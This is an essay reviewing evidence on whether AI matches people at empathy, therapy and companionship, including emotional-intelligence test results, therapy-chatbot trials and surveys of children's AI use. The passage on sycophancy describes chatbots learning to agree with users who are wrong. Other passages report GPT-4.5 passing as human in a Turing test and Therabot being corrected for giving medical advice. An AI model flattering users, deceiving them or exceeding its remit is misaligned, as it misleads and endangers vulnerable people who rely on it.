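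Making someone fall in love has also come off the list of things machines cannot do. *In praise of empathic AI* (Inzlicht, Cameron and colleagues, 2024) notes that the chatbot app Replika has about two million users, some of whom treat their chatbots as boyfriends or girlfriends and feel real affection for them. Falling in love remains on the list. The other person's feelings are evidence that a machine has made someone love it, but it is much harder to see what a machine could do to show that it loves someone back.

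Using the shrinking list to predict complete parity is also a generalisation from past machines, the habit that Turing distrusted. The abilities that machines matched first may have been the easy ones. Machines have enormous quantities of text, speech and labelled pictures to learn from, but no comparable record of what a hand feels as it buttons a child's coat. Still, people have wrongly said "never" often enough that anyone adding a new item to the list should be able to explain how it differs from the old ones.

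### The money in closing each gap

Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil run Mechanize, a company that aims to automate whole jobs. In *The future of AI is already written* (2025), they argue that competition will lead to full automation. For example, a cleaner with a better vacuum still has to be in the room, but a thousand robots could clean a thousand rooms with nobody there. AI that replaces workers will therefore outcompete AI that helps them, they argue, and any country that abstains will fall behind.

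They don't think anyone can hold this back for long. Inventors often reach the same idea independently. For example, representatives of Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day. If one company declines to build something, another will. They also say that attempts to forgo technologies that offer quick, overwhelming advantages, such as nuclear weapons, have failed.

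Barnett and colleagues have an obvious interest in this conclusion, and their essay ends with a job advertisement. In *Technocalvinism*, Drago rejects the essay's determinism and argues that people can steer which technologies arrive first. Barnett and colleagues also assert, without arguing for it, that a machine can in principle perform any task, so they need something like Chalmers's argument to support that premise. Nor does investment guarantee success. Brooks quotes the head of Tesla as saying that the company's humanoid robot could bring in $30 trillion in revenue, but he expects the billions going into such robots to fail to make them dexterous.

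The essay's treatment of human cloning also limits how widely its argument applies. Barnett and colleagues accept that countries have refrained from cloning people, and say this is because any competitive advantage would take decades to appear. A machine that put children to bed wouldn't give a country a quick, overwhelming advantage either, so parents could refuse it without causing an economic collapse.

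Companies also profit only from closing the gaps between machines and humans that customers notice. If a soothing voice sells equally well whether or not the machine feels anything, no company will earn more by building a machine that feels.

### Whether empathy needs feeling

Montemayor, Halpern and Fairweather (2021), in *In principle obstacles for empathic AI*, argue that empathic AI is "impossible, immoral, or both". They confine the argument to medical care, though they expect it to apply to other work that relies on empathy. They grant that AI may become good at cognitive empathy, but say it can't have emotional resonance, in which a listener's own feelings shift with another person's and help the listener imagine what an illness is like for a particular patient.

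A patient might mention, with obvious anxiety, that a headache kept coming back, and then wait to see whether the doctor has registered it. Patients tell more of their history to a doctor who seems attuned to them, are more likely to follow the treatment, and cope better with bad news.

Montemayor and colleagues base their case on attention and motivation, and say it doesn't require the doctor to have any special inner feeling. In their view, an AI system has no intention of helping anyone, so it can "care" for a patient only by accident. Anat Perry, a psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, makes a simpler argument from felt experience. She told a conference that chatbots can take another person's perspective and signal a wish to help. But when a chatbot says it feels someone's pain, "it's just faking it," Nautilus quotes her as saying, because sharing a feeling comes from having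 lived. *Considering the Role of Human Empathy in AI-Driven Therapy* likewise calls such a reply untruthful, however eloquent, because there is no experience behind it.

The medical evidence doesn't prove that empathic AI is impossible. Montemayor and colleagues attribute the benefits to the patient's sense that someone is listening and worrying, so a patient who had that sense with a machine might benefit in the same way. They answer that the machine would then be deceiving the patient, and that a patient who knew the truth probably wouldn't benefit in the same way. Deception is a reason not to use the machine, but it doesn't show that the machine can't do the job. The second answer is a prediction, which they say needs testing.

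*Empathy in AI for Health and Care Settings* points out that health care usually defines empathy as understanding a patient's feelings and communicating that understanding. A surgeon can meet that definition without feeling anything for the patient, so demanding real feeling from AI holds it to a higher standard than human surgeons have to meet.

It is also not clear that machines must always lack feeling. Christov-Moore, Reggente and colleagues (2023) want researchers to build "artificially vulnerable" machines with full empathy, because they fear that AI with only the cognitive part of empathy will behave like a sociopath. Montemayor and colleagues share this fear and compare such AI to psychopathic patients who read emotions well but feel no remorse. But they doubt the remedy, arguing that even an artificially conscious system would lack the social and emotional motivation that empathy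 needs. Chalmers thinks a system with the same internal computational structure as a brain would have a mind like ours. That might apply to a brain emulation, but it doesn't support the idea that a chatbot feels anything.

The argument from feeling is persuasive about current AI. Applied to every possible machine, it depends on an unsolved question about consciousness or motivation, and a forecast that machines will match human abilities can be correct whatever the answer.

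### Care that costs the giver nothing

Perry also makes an argument that doesn't depend on what machines feel. In *Empathy as a predictive signal (2026)*, she proposes that people value empathy partly because they use it to judge how close a relationship is and whether the other person will stand by them later. Empathy loses some of this value when it becomes effortless or automated. In *The Predictive Value of Empathy or Why We Devalue Empathy From AI*, Perry (2026) says AI replies lose credibility as "costly signals", which are signs that people believe because they take effort to give. In her experiments, perceived human effort strongly predicted empathy, trust and support.

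When a friend gives up an evening to sit with someone whose father has died, she may say nothing clever, but giving up the evening is evidence that she will answer the phone next month. A chatbot can keep a million people company at once, so its company doesn't show any of them that they matter in particular.

Better AI can't answer this objection, which should grow stronger as AI gets cheaper. The other arguments against parity may weaken as machines improve.

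People value an identical reply more when they believe a person wrote it, according to *Why Human Empathy Still Matters in the Age of AI* (Steigman, 2025), but that doesn't mean everyone will choose a human. In an experiment by Perry, described in Nautilus, 60% of people chose an immediate response from a chatbot, while 40% were willing to wait up to two years for one from a human. It is remarkable that so many would wait, but someone who is upset tonight may have little use for a human reply in two years.

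Inzlicht and colleagues start from that person's point of view. They ask whether AI's expressions of empathy leave people feeling understood and cared for, and set aside whether AI really has empathy. They point out that human empathy has serious faults, since people tire of empathizing, avoid doing it with strangers and favor their own group. ChatGPT showed none of these tendencies when they tested it with prompts based on classic psychology experiments. They also think people can benefit from empathy they know is simulated, much as viewers become involved with fictional television characters.

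Their informal tests of an early chatbot are weak evidence about AI in general. The argument is a good reply to anyone who thinks simulated empathy must be worthless, but a weaker reply to Perry. Inzlicht and colleagues largely admit this. They accept that people may feel most cared for when someone has willingly made an effort, and call it an open question.

They also warn that people who get used to AI's tireless sympathy may be disappointed by their friends' more limited sympathy, or may let AI console others for them and lose the skill. Unconditional support could also encourage someone to keep treating a partner badly. In a later essay, *AI Alarmism Trades on Fear, Not Facts*, Inzlicht and Cameron call themselves "cautious optimists". Wenger, Cameron and Orlandi argue in a chapter that neither human nor AI empathy is inherently superior, and that the better choice depends on what the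 recipient needs at the time.

### Hands and bodies

Turing's test doesn't require a machine to have a body. The judge reads typed answers and can't see or touch the contestants, and Turing hoped only that machines would compete with people "in all purely intellectual fields". HLMI is far more demanding because it also includes physical tasks, such as dressing a reluctant toddler.

The sceptics deny that machines can yet match humans at handling objects. Brooks points out that researchers have been working on the problem for more than 65 years. A robot arm at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology was stacking blocks by 1961, and the most common robot hand is still a pair of parallel fingers, a design from the mid-1960s. Robots with more human-like hands may do one task well in a video, but they don't generalise much beyond it.

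Brooks thinks the current approach leaves out touch. Companies such as Figure and Tesla have been training humanoids largely on videos of people using their hands, which show movements but not forces. In an article on his argument, Fortune (2025) reports that a human hand has about 17,000 sensors for light touch alone. Brooks calls it "pure fantasy thinking" to expect humanoids to do manual work as well as people, and at a lower price, within decades. His company makes wheeled warehouse robots, so he too has a commercial interest.

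Figure has since produced some evidence against him. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that the company's robots completed 56% of trials of household tasks in 30 homes they had not been in before, counting only trials in which the robot finished the whole task. A model that had not learned from Figure's data on human behaviour completed only 9%. So data on human behaviour does seem to help robots cope with unfamiliar rooms.

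The tasks, however, were tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds. Benjie Holson, a colleague of Brooks, had already explained why towels are among the easier jobs: a robot can fold them by sight with a simple pinching grip, and being off by a centimetre or more doesn't matter. Holson proposes harder tests that any eight-year-old could pass, such as hanging up a shirt with one sleeve inside out or cleaning peanut butter off its own hand. A robot that fails at housework almost half the time should not be trusted to lift a baby out of the bath.

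Many people are spending money to close this gap in dexterity. *Can a humanoid robot clean your house?* (Frandino, 2026) describes a company betting that humanoids can clean cluttered homes, and The Economist's *Humanoid robots are coming—sooner than you think* (2026) suggests that the home may be their first destination. Brooks himself expects there to be many robots called humanoids in fifteen years, though he thinks they will look like neither people nor today's models. Of the arguments against parity, lack of dexterity has the best evidence today, but it is also the most likely to become outdated.

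Better robotic hands would not satisfy some people who think care needs a body. *Why care resists coding*, an essay on medical AI, presents care as a relationship between people who are both vulnerable. Even with perfect hands, a robot would not share the vulnerability of a night nurse, who can be tired, catch the patient's infection and be frightened by it.

### Roles that depend on who fills them

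The same essay argues that medical AI lacks "role-based answerability". A doctor owes the patient an explanation and has to answer for mistakes, because that is part of being the patient's doctor. The objection is mainly to AI that replaces a clinician's contact with patients, so AI that helps a clinician who remains responsible may be acceptable.

The point seems stronger for parents. A babysitter who tells better stories than a child's mother does not become the mother. Nobody chose the mother by comparing candidates, so a better candidate wouldn't be a reason to replace her. Someone who argues this way can accept that AI will outperform a mother at everything she does for her child, because they think being a mother is more than doing those things well.

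Biology can't fully explain what makes someone a parent, since adoptive parents are parents too. They become parents by taking lasting responsibility for a child. An AI that did the same for eighteen years might still not be answerable to the child as a parent is. A woman of thirty can reproach her father for something he did when she was six, and he can apologise. If an AI had raised her, its maker might have withdrawn it by then. But this difference depends partly on law and custom, which can change.

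Friendship is a harder case because no court decides who counts as a friend. A lonely teenager may call a chatbot his best friend and mean it. Anyone who disagrees will probably say that friends have to care about each other, which leads back to the argument about whether machines can feel.

Even where the argument from role holds, it gives parents less reassurance than they might hope for. It doesn't contradict forecasts of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), because those forecasts exclude the advantages of simply being human. And a girl whose mother is irreplaceable can still talk to a machine every evening.

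### A frightened child at bedtime

A five-year-old wakes at eleven at night, certain something is in the wardrobe. A toy bear with a chatbot inside is beside her, and her father is asleep in the next room.

If the measure is whether she calms down, a researcher could have the bear respond on some nights and the father on others, and time how long she takes to settle. The bear answers at once, never sounds annoyed and can talk about the wardrobe for an hour. But it can't open the wardrobe door, change a wet sheet or hold her. These are limits of ability that a better robot might not have. The result also depends on how long the study runs, since a child who falls asleep in ten minutes tonight may wake more often next month.

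Parity is possible on this measure, and no argument about feeling, cost or role can rule it out in advance, though all three could affect the outcome. *What Is Required for Empathic AI? (2024)* argues that an empathic system needs different abilities for different uses, and that in some uses people need to feel that someone truly cares about them. If the girl settles only when she believes that someone truly cares about her, the bear will have to make her believe it.

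If observers instead rate transcripts without knowing who spoke, the bear will probably do well, because chatbots already score highly for empathy in writing. The girl's father may say "Budge up," get in beside her and fall asleep, which would score badly because the transcript would show only his words. Inzlicht and colleagues warn that how the recipient feels matters more than what onlookers think, but it is hard to interview a five-year-old about her feelings at eleven at night.

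Perry, and Montemayor and colleagues, would fail the bear on a test of whether it cared, however well it talked. Whether the father passes depends on what caring means. He may be too tired to share his daughter's fear, so he could fail a strict test of affective empathy. But he got up, which is some evidence that he will get up tomorrow, and he is responsible for her. On another night he might stay on the landing and listen while the bear talks, and he would still be caring for her even though the bear isn't.

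Inzlicht and colleagues insist that people should know when empathy comes from a source that most people would assume has no real emotions. They consider it unethical for a technology to work only because its users are naive. An adult can know that a chatbot feels nothing and still take comfort from it. A five-year-old may not be able to do both, so the bear might comfort her only because she misunderstands what it is. If she asks whether it loves her, the truthful answer is probably no, and hearing that could leave her awake again.

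## How AI compares with people at empathy and social skill

AI systems now outscore most people on written tests of emotional understanding. *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests* (Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro, 2025) gave five established tests to six large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The models averaged 81%, compared with 56% for the people who took the tests when psychologists first validated them.

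Each question describes a situation and offers several answers. In one, an unpleasant supervisor leaves Alfonso's workplace, and the test-taker must choose whether Alfonso will most likely feel joy, hope, regret, relief or sadness. In another, a colleague who is losing his job starts to cry ten minutes before the test-taker has a meeting. The options include cancelling the meeting to have coffee with him and telling him the meeting is too important to miss.

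| What the test asks | Models | Original human sample | New adult sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| What someone in a difficult situation should do | 78% | 52% | 69% |
| What someone is most likely to feel | 78% | 60% | 63% |
| Which two emotions someone is feeling | 85% | 67% | 68% |
| How to handle one's own emotions at work | 86% | 56% | 54% |
| How to handle a colleague's emotions | 75% | 45% | 54% |

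The last column comes from 467 British and American adults whom Schlegel and colleagues recruited online. These adults took shortened versions of the first two tests.

These tests measure cognitive empathy, and all six models scored more than one standard deviation above the original human average, a level that only about one person in six reaches. But the questions supply everything the test-taker needs, whereas a mother whose son says that school was "fine" first has to notice that something is wrong.

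### Whether the tests were fair to people

Most of the original human test-takers were university students. The new adults did somewhat better, averaging 62% across the five tests, which cuts the models' lead from 25 points to about 19.

Two of the tests may also put people at a disadvantage. They ask people what they would think or do at work, so someone who admits that they would brood over a boss's criticism loses marks. The models, according to Schlegel and colleagues, were told to choose the correct option. On the test about handling one's own emotions, people averaged only 54% to 56%, when random guessing would earn 50%, probably as much because they answered candidly as because they didn't know the best response. Schlegel and colleagues see this as an advantage for AI, since people who know the best response may be too tired or busy to give it, while a model can perform at its best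 every time.

The models may have seen some of the questions in the text they were trained on, since the full questions for three of the tests are available online. But copyright protects the questions about handling one's own emotions, so Schlegel and colleagues could only summarise them in their article. The models scored highest on that test. If they had only memorised answers, they should have done worse on it. This evidence is only suggestive, because copyrighted questions could still have been in the training data.

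Schlegel and colleagues also had ChatGPT-4 write new questions for all five tests. People found the new versions about as hard as the originals overall, and few of the new scenarios closely resembled old ones. The quality was uneven, though. People averaged 93% on the new version of one test, which made it nearly useless for distinguishing stronger test-takers from weaker ones.

Psychologists decided which answers were correct, often on the basis of published theories of emotion, which gives an advantage to a model that has learned those theories. The tests come from Australia and Switzerland, and the best way to calm an angry relative may be different in Lagos or Seoul.

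### Written replies to people in distress

Researchers have also compared AI and human replies to people who are upset, and AI usually does better. *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (2026) cites Ong and colleagues, who pooled 19 comparisons and estimated AI's advantage at 0.54 standard deviations. If ratings follow a bell curve, readers would prefer a randomly chosen AI reply to a randomly chosen human one about 65% of the time.

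In the same paper, three models, including GPT-4 Turbo, and people with a background in psychology replied to 101 Reddit posts from people seeking support. Readers' average empathy rating was 3.71 for the human replies and between 4.14 and 4.20 for the models. "Templatic" in the title means that the models' replies tend to follow a formula. People may not notice this in a single reply but probably would after fifty from the same source, which one-off ratings can't measure.

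The lead is especially large in medicine. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* reviews eight studies that measured empathy, and in most of them AI did at least as well as doctors. In one, clinicians judged 45.1% of ChatGPT's answers to patients' questions on an online forum to be empathetic, compared with 4.6% of the doctors' answers. In another, 64 patients rated ChatGPT-4's empathy at an average of 4.18 out of 5 and expert physicians' at 2.70. *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals* (2026) found AI ahead in 13 of 15 comparisons and dermatologists ahead in the other two.

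Doctors on a public forum are a weak comparison, because they may be answering strangers in a hurry. For a stronger one, Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht (2025), in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, recruited five volunteers from a Toronto crisis line. The volunteers and GPT-4 each replied to ten short accounts of good and bad experiences. On average, 247 people rated GPT-4's replies 4.08 out of 5 for compassion and the volunteers' replies 3.47. Readers who didn't know the source judged GPT-4's reply better 74% of the time. GPT-4's lead was larger for bad experiences than for good ones.

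Crisis volunteers, however, work by telephone, where they can ask questions, soften their voices or wait. Writing one message to an imaginary stranger uses little of that training. In a side comparison, readers found the volunteers' replies no more compassionate than those of ordinary people the researchers had picked for writing well.

People may also be better at feeling empathy than at putting it into words. Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2026), in *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication*, asked 968 people to support a chatbot that played someone with realistic troubles. Over 2,904 conversations, participants reported feeling empathy but systematically failed to express it. Personal coaching from an AI helped them express it considerably better, without making everyone sound alike. So rating studies partly measure how well people write sympathetic messages.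 That skill is useful, but people can also show they care in other ways, such as bringing someone soup.

Ratings also depend on which part of empathy researchers ask about. *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (Festor, Snels and Kleinberg, 2026) compared relationship advice from AI and from people in two experiments, with 641 and 500 participants. Readers thought the AI showed more understanding and a stronger wish to help, but neither source consistently scored higher on emotional empathy, which is closer to sharing a feeling.

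These experiments show that AI can identify what matters to someone in a written account and acknowledge it well, which is applied cognitive empathy. But each exchange stops after one reply, so the experiments don't test how AI responds when someone says it has misunderstood them, or how it decides whether to contact them again the next day.

### What a label changes

Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, tested whether people value the same words less when they think a machine wrote them. Participants described their own emotional situations and received AI-written replies, which the researchers labelled as coming from either AI or a person. Across nine studies with 6,282 participants, people found the replies labelled as human more empathic and supportive, and felt better after reading them. The difference came mainly from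 replies that stressed shared feeling and care. Participants who suspected that the supposed human had used AI also gave lower ratings.

AI wrote all the replies, so poorer writing can't explain this label effect. The effect is evidence about how much people care who is speaking, not about AI's cognitive empathy. It could also affect people who never use AI for comfort. For example, a daughter may value her father's birthday message less if she suspects a chatbot wrote it, even if he wrote it himself.

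The strength of the label effect varies between studies. Festor and colleagues found only limited evidence of it. When Ovsyannikova and colleagues told readers whether AI or a human had written each reply, GPT-4's lead over the crisis volunteers fell from 0.83 points to 0.38. In both studies the raters were onlookers, and a label may matter less to someone who isn't seeking comfort. Ovsyannikova and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people received replies to their own problems and, when the labels were accurate, felt equally heard by AI and by humans.

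In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026) found that participants overall preferred to hear from a human, yet gave higher ratings to the AI replies they chose. Participants imagined painful events, such as arriving to visit their father and learning that he had died in his sleep. They then chose whether to read a reply from a human or an AI, and always got the source they picked. In the first three studies, they chose the human between 57% and 62% of the time. In a fourth, 148 people made the same choice about situations from their own lives.

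Participants also thought that the AI had put in more effort. This fits poorly with Perry's argument that people value empathy because it demands something of the giver. Apparently, a chatbot's long, attentive reply can look effortful even to readers who know a chatbot wrote it. In the second study, however, perceived effort was a stronger predictor of feeling heard for human replies than for AI replies.

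The third study by Wenger and colleagues also tests how much AI's lead depends on who writes the human replies. In the second study, undergraduate research assistants wrote them, and AI led on empathy by 0.83 points on a seven-point scale. The third study used better human replies, collected by Ovsyannikova and colleagues, and the lead shrank to 0.18 points. The situations and the AI replies changed too, so the better human replies may not explain the whole drop. Still, a chatbot that clearly beats an average stranger at empathy may be only slightly ahead of someone who is good at it.

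These experiments also didn't compare AI with anyone who already knew the recipient. Most people have someone like that to turn to, which is better than turning to a stranger. For example, after a father's death, a friend's message may be clumsy, but the friend may know that the father was difficult and that the funeral will be awkward.

### Passing for a person

Holding a live conversation is harder than writing a single reply, because the other person can react. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) ran 1,023 rounds of the test with students and online volunteers. In each round, an interrogator texted with a person and an AI system at the same time for up to five minutes, then judged which was the person.

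Interrogators picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time, so they found it more convincing than the actual people. But this happened only when its instructions told it to play an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. When the instructions simply told it to convince the interrogator that it was human, its share fell to 36%. Interrogators picked ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, 23% of the time, which suggests that they were not just guessing.

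In half of the rounds, interrogators asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences. Questions about human experiences were among the least useful for spotting the machine, and saying something bizarre worked much better.

Sounding human for five minutes takes some understanding of what another person expects to hear, so the result is indirect evidence of cognitive empathy. It isn't evidence of kindness, because the interrogators weren't looking for comfort and the typical game lasted only eight messages.

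Jones and Bergen also regard the test as a measure of how well a model can deceive people. It tests persuasion in a narrow sense, since GPT-4.5 convinced strangers of something false, but those strangers had little reason to care whether it was true. Talking a frightened patient into surgery, or a teenager out of a bad relationship, means changing the mind of someone with a lot at stake, and success in a guessing game is weak evidence that a model can do that.

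### AI as a therapist

Therapy trials come closer to the help people want, because they can measure whether someone gets better. The most recent, *AI-generated vs. human therapist feedback in internet-based CBT for social anxiety disorder* (Hlynsson, Andersson and Carlbring, 2026), recruited 263 adults for a nine-week trial of an online course in cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which helps people change unhelpful thoughts and habits. Some participants received weekly written feedback from one of 13 human therapists, most of them psychology students in their final semester of clinical training. Others received feedback from an OpenAI model, which was GPT-5.1 for most of the trial. The researchers told about half of each group the wrong source, to separate the effect of the source from the effect of what participants believed about it.

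Social anxiety fell substantially with both kinds of feedback. At the end, patients with AI feedback scored an estimated 1.15 points worse on a 68-point scale, a very small difference. The researchers had set out to show that AI was at most 3.32 points worse, but the plausible range extended to 5.91 points worse. They stopped early with 263 of the planned 480 participants, too few to determine whether AI was within the 3.32-point limit.

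Patients who took the course without any feedback also improved about as much as those who got it. Fewer than half of the no-feedback group completed the final questionnaire, so the finding is shaky. If it holds, the trial compared AI and humans at giving feedback that made little difference to the patients.

Before treatment, 74% of the people screened for the trial found human feedback more credible than AI feedback. Yet what the researchers told patients about who wrote their feedback had no detectable effect on their symptoms or on how well they felt they worked with the writer. The effect of labelling feedback as human or AI may fade when someone gets practical help with homework exercises over several weeks. But the deception only partly worked, because many patients remained unsure who had written to them.

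*Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators of conversational AI–based mental health* (Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger trial, in which AI appears to have done better than human therapists. The trial assigned 977 distressed Israeli students to a chatbot called Kai, group therapy or a waiting list for 12 weeks. On a 21-point anxiety scale, the average fell from 7.2 to 6.3 with Kai. It rose from 7.5 to 8.7 with group therapy, exactly as it did on the waiting list.

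Kai beat group therapy on anxiety, but that was a low bar because group therapy did nothing for anxiety in this trial. Group therapy did help with depression, and Kai's lead on that measure was too small to pass the researchers' own statistical threshold. Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues report similar results for 995 students, apparently from the same trial, in *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms*. Shoshani told HCPLive that users found Kai about as warm and competent as the human group therapists, but that it is "not a therapist."

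*A Cognitive Layer Architecture to Support Large-Language Model Performance in Psychotherapy Interactions* (Rollwage, Juchems and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which 227 people had a live therapy session with a general chatbot, the same kind of chatbot plus software from the company Limbic, or a licensed therapist. Twenty-two clinicians then rated the transcripts without knowing which was which. According to Limbic's summary, the chatbots with its software outscored the therapists on every measure, including empathy and avoiding harm. The participants rated those chatbots and the therapists about equally.

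Limbic has an obvious interest in this result. Only six human therapists took part, according to Emora Health, and all sessions took place by text. That would put a therapist who relies on noticing when a patient stops making eye contact at a disadvantage. Other chatbots have done less well. PsyPost describes a study in which one met the usual standard for competent CBT in 30 of 65 sessions, with wide variation between conversations.

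In the best-known trial, researchers at Dartmouth College tested a chatbot called Therabot in 2025. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) describes 106 participants with depression, anxiety or an eating disorder. Symptoms of depression fell by 51% on average, according to ScienceBlog's *AI Therapist Matches Human Care in Groundbreaking Mental Health Trial*. MPR News' *The (artificial intelligence) therapist can see you now* (2025) reported that such bots could work as well as human clinicians or better. But the trial compared Therabot only with a waiting list, so the comparison with therapists relied on results from other studies, whose patients may have been more or less ill to begin with.

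The trial in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) also had no human therapist for comparison. It compared a therapy chatbot with ordinary ChatGPT and with no treatment. Both chatbots reduced depression, and neither was clearly better. An older chatbot, Woebot, did about as well as a clinician-led CBT group over four weeks, but the report of that trial gave neither an effect size nor a significance test, according to *Digital Conversational Agents for the Mental Health of Treatment-Seeking Youth*.

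The trials give good reason to think that a carefully built chatbot helps some people more than waiting does, but they don't yet show that it helps as much as a good therapist.

### Telling people what they want to hear

Sycophancy is the tendency of AI systems to tell users what they want to hear. Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their replies, and most people enjoy agreement, so a model can learn to agree with users even when they are wrong.

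The same problem can affect studies of empathy. Ovsyannikova and colleagues measured how validating replies were, and their definition included agreeing with the person as well as acknowledging their feelings. GPT-4 scored 3.54 and the crisis volunteers scored 3.24. Some of that lead may come from skill and some from a greater readiness to agree, but it isn't possible to tell from the ratings how much comes from each.

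Suppose a 14-year-old writes that her best friend has betrayed her by sitting with someone else at lunch. She could get either of two replies. Both say that this must hurt, but the first adds that she deserves more loyal friends, while the second asks whether she has talked to her friend about it. An onlooker might well find the first more compassionate, but she is more likely to still have her friend a month later if she gets the second.

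Good help can also feel unpleasant at the time. In the trial by Hlynsson and colleagues, social anxiety fell sharply, yet 47% of patients reported more anxiety as a negative effect. The researchers think this is normal for a treatment in which people face what they fear. A chatbot designed only to make each conversation pleasant would leave out facing those fears, which is the part of the treatment that works.

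An app's popularity is a poor guide to how much it helps people. McFadyen, Habicht and colleagues (2024), in *AI-enabled conversational agent increases engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy*, compared a Limbic app with digital workbooks over six weeks. People engaged with the app 2.4 times as much, but it was only as effective as the workbooks.

Rollwage and colleagues warn that general-purpose chatbots can reinforce harmful beliefs and even delusions. Limbic sells a remedy, so it has a reason to stress the danger, but the concern is plausible. Someone convinced that his neighbours are spying on him needs a listener who takes his fear seriously without agreeing that it is justified.

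None of the experiments described here measured sycophancy directly. Researchers could do this by collecting accounts from people who are partly in the wrong and checking whether AI and human helpers tell them that. They would also have to follow up later, because people might at first rate the honest helpers lower.

### Where AI has matched people, and what the experiments leave out

AI has at least matched people at working out someone's likely feelings from a written description, choosing a sensible response to a set problem, writing one supportive message to a stranger, and passing for human in a short text chat. It may also match people in a single typed therapy session, but the best evidence for this is one company's trial of its own product. Most of these results come from models that developers have since replaced, so current systems may well do better.

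Better scores on those tasks would still be little evidence of how AI does in long relationships. The longest of these trials lasted 12 weeks, with a follow-up three months later. It tracked symptoms, but not whether participants could fall out with the chatbot and make up, or whether its sympathy had started to sound repetitive.

All of the AI systems also dealt with one person at a time, so these experiments don't show whether an AI can handle a group. When a class laughs at a boy's mistake, for example, the teacher has to protect him without making him look weak, and stop the others without starting a feud. Someone can be excellent at private conversation and hopeless at this, and the same might be true of an AI.

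None of the AI systems was physically present either. They communicated through text, which suits systems built on language, while group therapy in the Kai trial took place face to face. Many parents do most of their comforting in ways that text leaves out, such as putting a hand on a child's shoulder or sitting quietly with them in the car.

The AI in these studies also didn't bear responsibility for the outcome, because people stood ready to step in. In the trial by Hlynsson and colleagues, a psychologist checked every AI message but changed none. Clinicians reviewed signs of acute distress that Kai's software had flagged. *What 2026 Research Says About AI Mental Health Chatbots*, a vendor's blog post, reports that staff in the Therabot trial intervened 15 times over suicidal thoughts and corrected the chatbot 13 times when it tried to give medical advice. A teenager who talks to an ordinary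 chatbot may have nobody ready to intervene.

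## What AI companions do to children's ties with people

Children mostly use AI for schoolwork, information and fun, and only a small minority say they use it for company. Many more ask it for advice they might otherwise get from a parent or friend. Either use could replace people in a child's life, but it is unclear whether this is happening, because the best experiments didn't study children.

### How many children use AI as a friend

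Estimates of how many children use AI companions range from about one in twenty to three in four, largely because researchers count different things. Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, surveyed 1,950 children aged 10 to 17 in February and March 2026. *Talking to machines* (Herbert, Lister and colleagues, 2026) reports that 78% had used an AI assistant such as ChatGPT, but only 8% had ever used an app marketed as an AI companion, and 4% had done so in the past four weeks.

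But a child doesn't need a companion app to use AI for company. Of the children who had used either kind of tool, 54% had used it for something personal or social. That is about 43% of all the children surveyed. These uses include talking about feelings or problems (22% of users) and hanging out or chatting "a bit like a friend" (17%). They also include asking about physical health (33%), and a question about a sprained ankle, for example, may replace no more than a short conversation with a parent.

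Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital surveyed about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. Gault (2026) reports in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* that 68% had asked AI for advice and 33% had used it as a companion. Many respondents were adults, so these figures are not rates for children.

Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that studies children's use of technology, has produced both the highest and the lowest figures for teenagers' use of AI companions. Its 2025 survey of Americans aged 13 to 17, cited in *I am here for you* (Kim, Xie and Yang, 2025), found that about three quarters had used one. The survey's definition was broad enough to include ChatGPT when a teenager used it to talk about their day or act out a social situation. In April 2026 the organisation surveyed 539 teenagers aged 12 to 17 in Denmark,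 the Netherlands, Poland and Spain, and found that 5% used AI for companionship and 18% for personal advice (Della Volpe, Arthur and colleagues, 2026, *What Kids and Families Think About AI Across the EU*). The report describes some of the uses in the survey as "primary", so the 5% may leave out teenagers who chat with AI only now and then.

| Who | What researchers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
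| Teenagers aged 12–17 in four EU countries | Using AI for companionship | 5% |
| Australians aged 10–17 | Ever using an app marketed as a companion | 8% |
| Australians aged 10–17 | Ever using any AI to hang out or chat | about 13% |
| People aged 15–22 in 16 countries | Using AI as a companion | 33% |
| Americans aged 13–17 | Ever using an AI companion, broadly defined | about 75% |

Survey results for adults also depend on definitions. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), from Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, classes 27% of American adults who use the internet as "AI companion users", but this would include someone who had only used a chatbot for amusement. One in five of these companion users, or about 5% of all adults online, had turned to AI when lonely, and 31% of companion users considered their chatbot a friend.

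### Which children use companions, and what parents know

Children who may have a harder time finding company use companion apps more. In the Australian survey, 17% of children with a diagnosed mental health condition had used one, compared with 7% of children without any disability. Among teenagers who were gay, bisexual, otherwise not straight or unsure of their sexuality, 27% had used one, compared with 8% of straight teenagers. The 27% figure comes from only 96 teenagers, so the true share could be quite different.

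Older teenagers were more likely to ask AI for advice, but children aged 10 to 12 who used AI were more likely than teenagers to hang out with it (21% against 15%). Of the children who confided in ChatGPT, just 9% raised personal matters the first time they used it, while about a third did so after a few uses and another third after many. A child whose parent installed an app for spelling practice could therefore start confiding in it later.

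In the European survey, 20% of parents believed that teenagers use AI for companionship, while 5% of teenagers said they used it that way. Della Volpe and colleagues conclude that parents overestimate this use, although the two figures aren't directly comparable, because the parents were describing teenagers in general. But Herbert and colleagues found that only 43% of parents whose children used companion apps knew about it, compared with 85% of parents whose children used an assistant.

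### Most teenagers still prefer people

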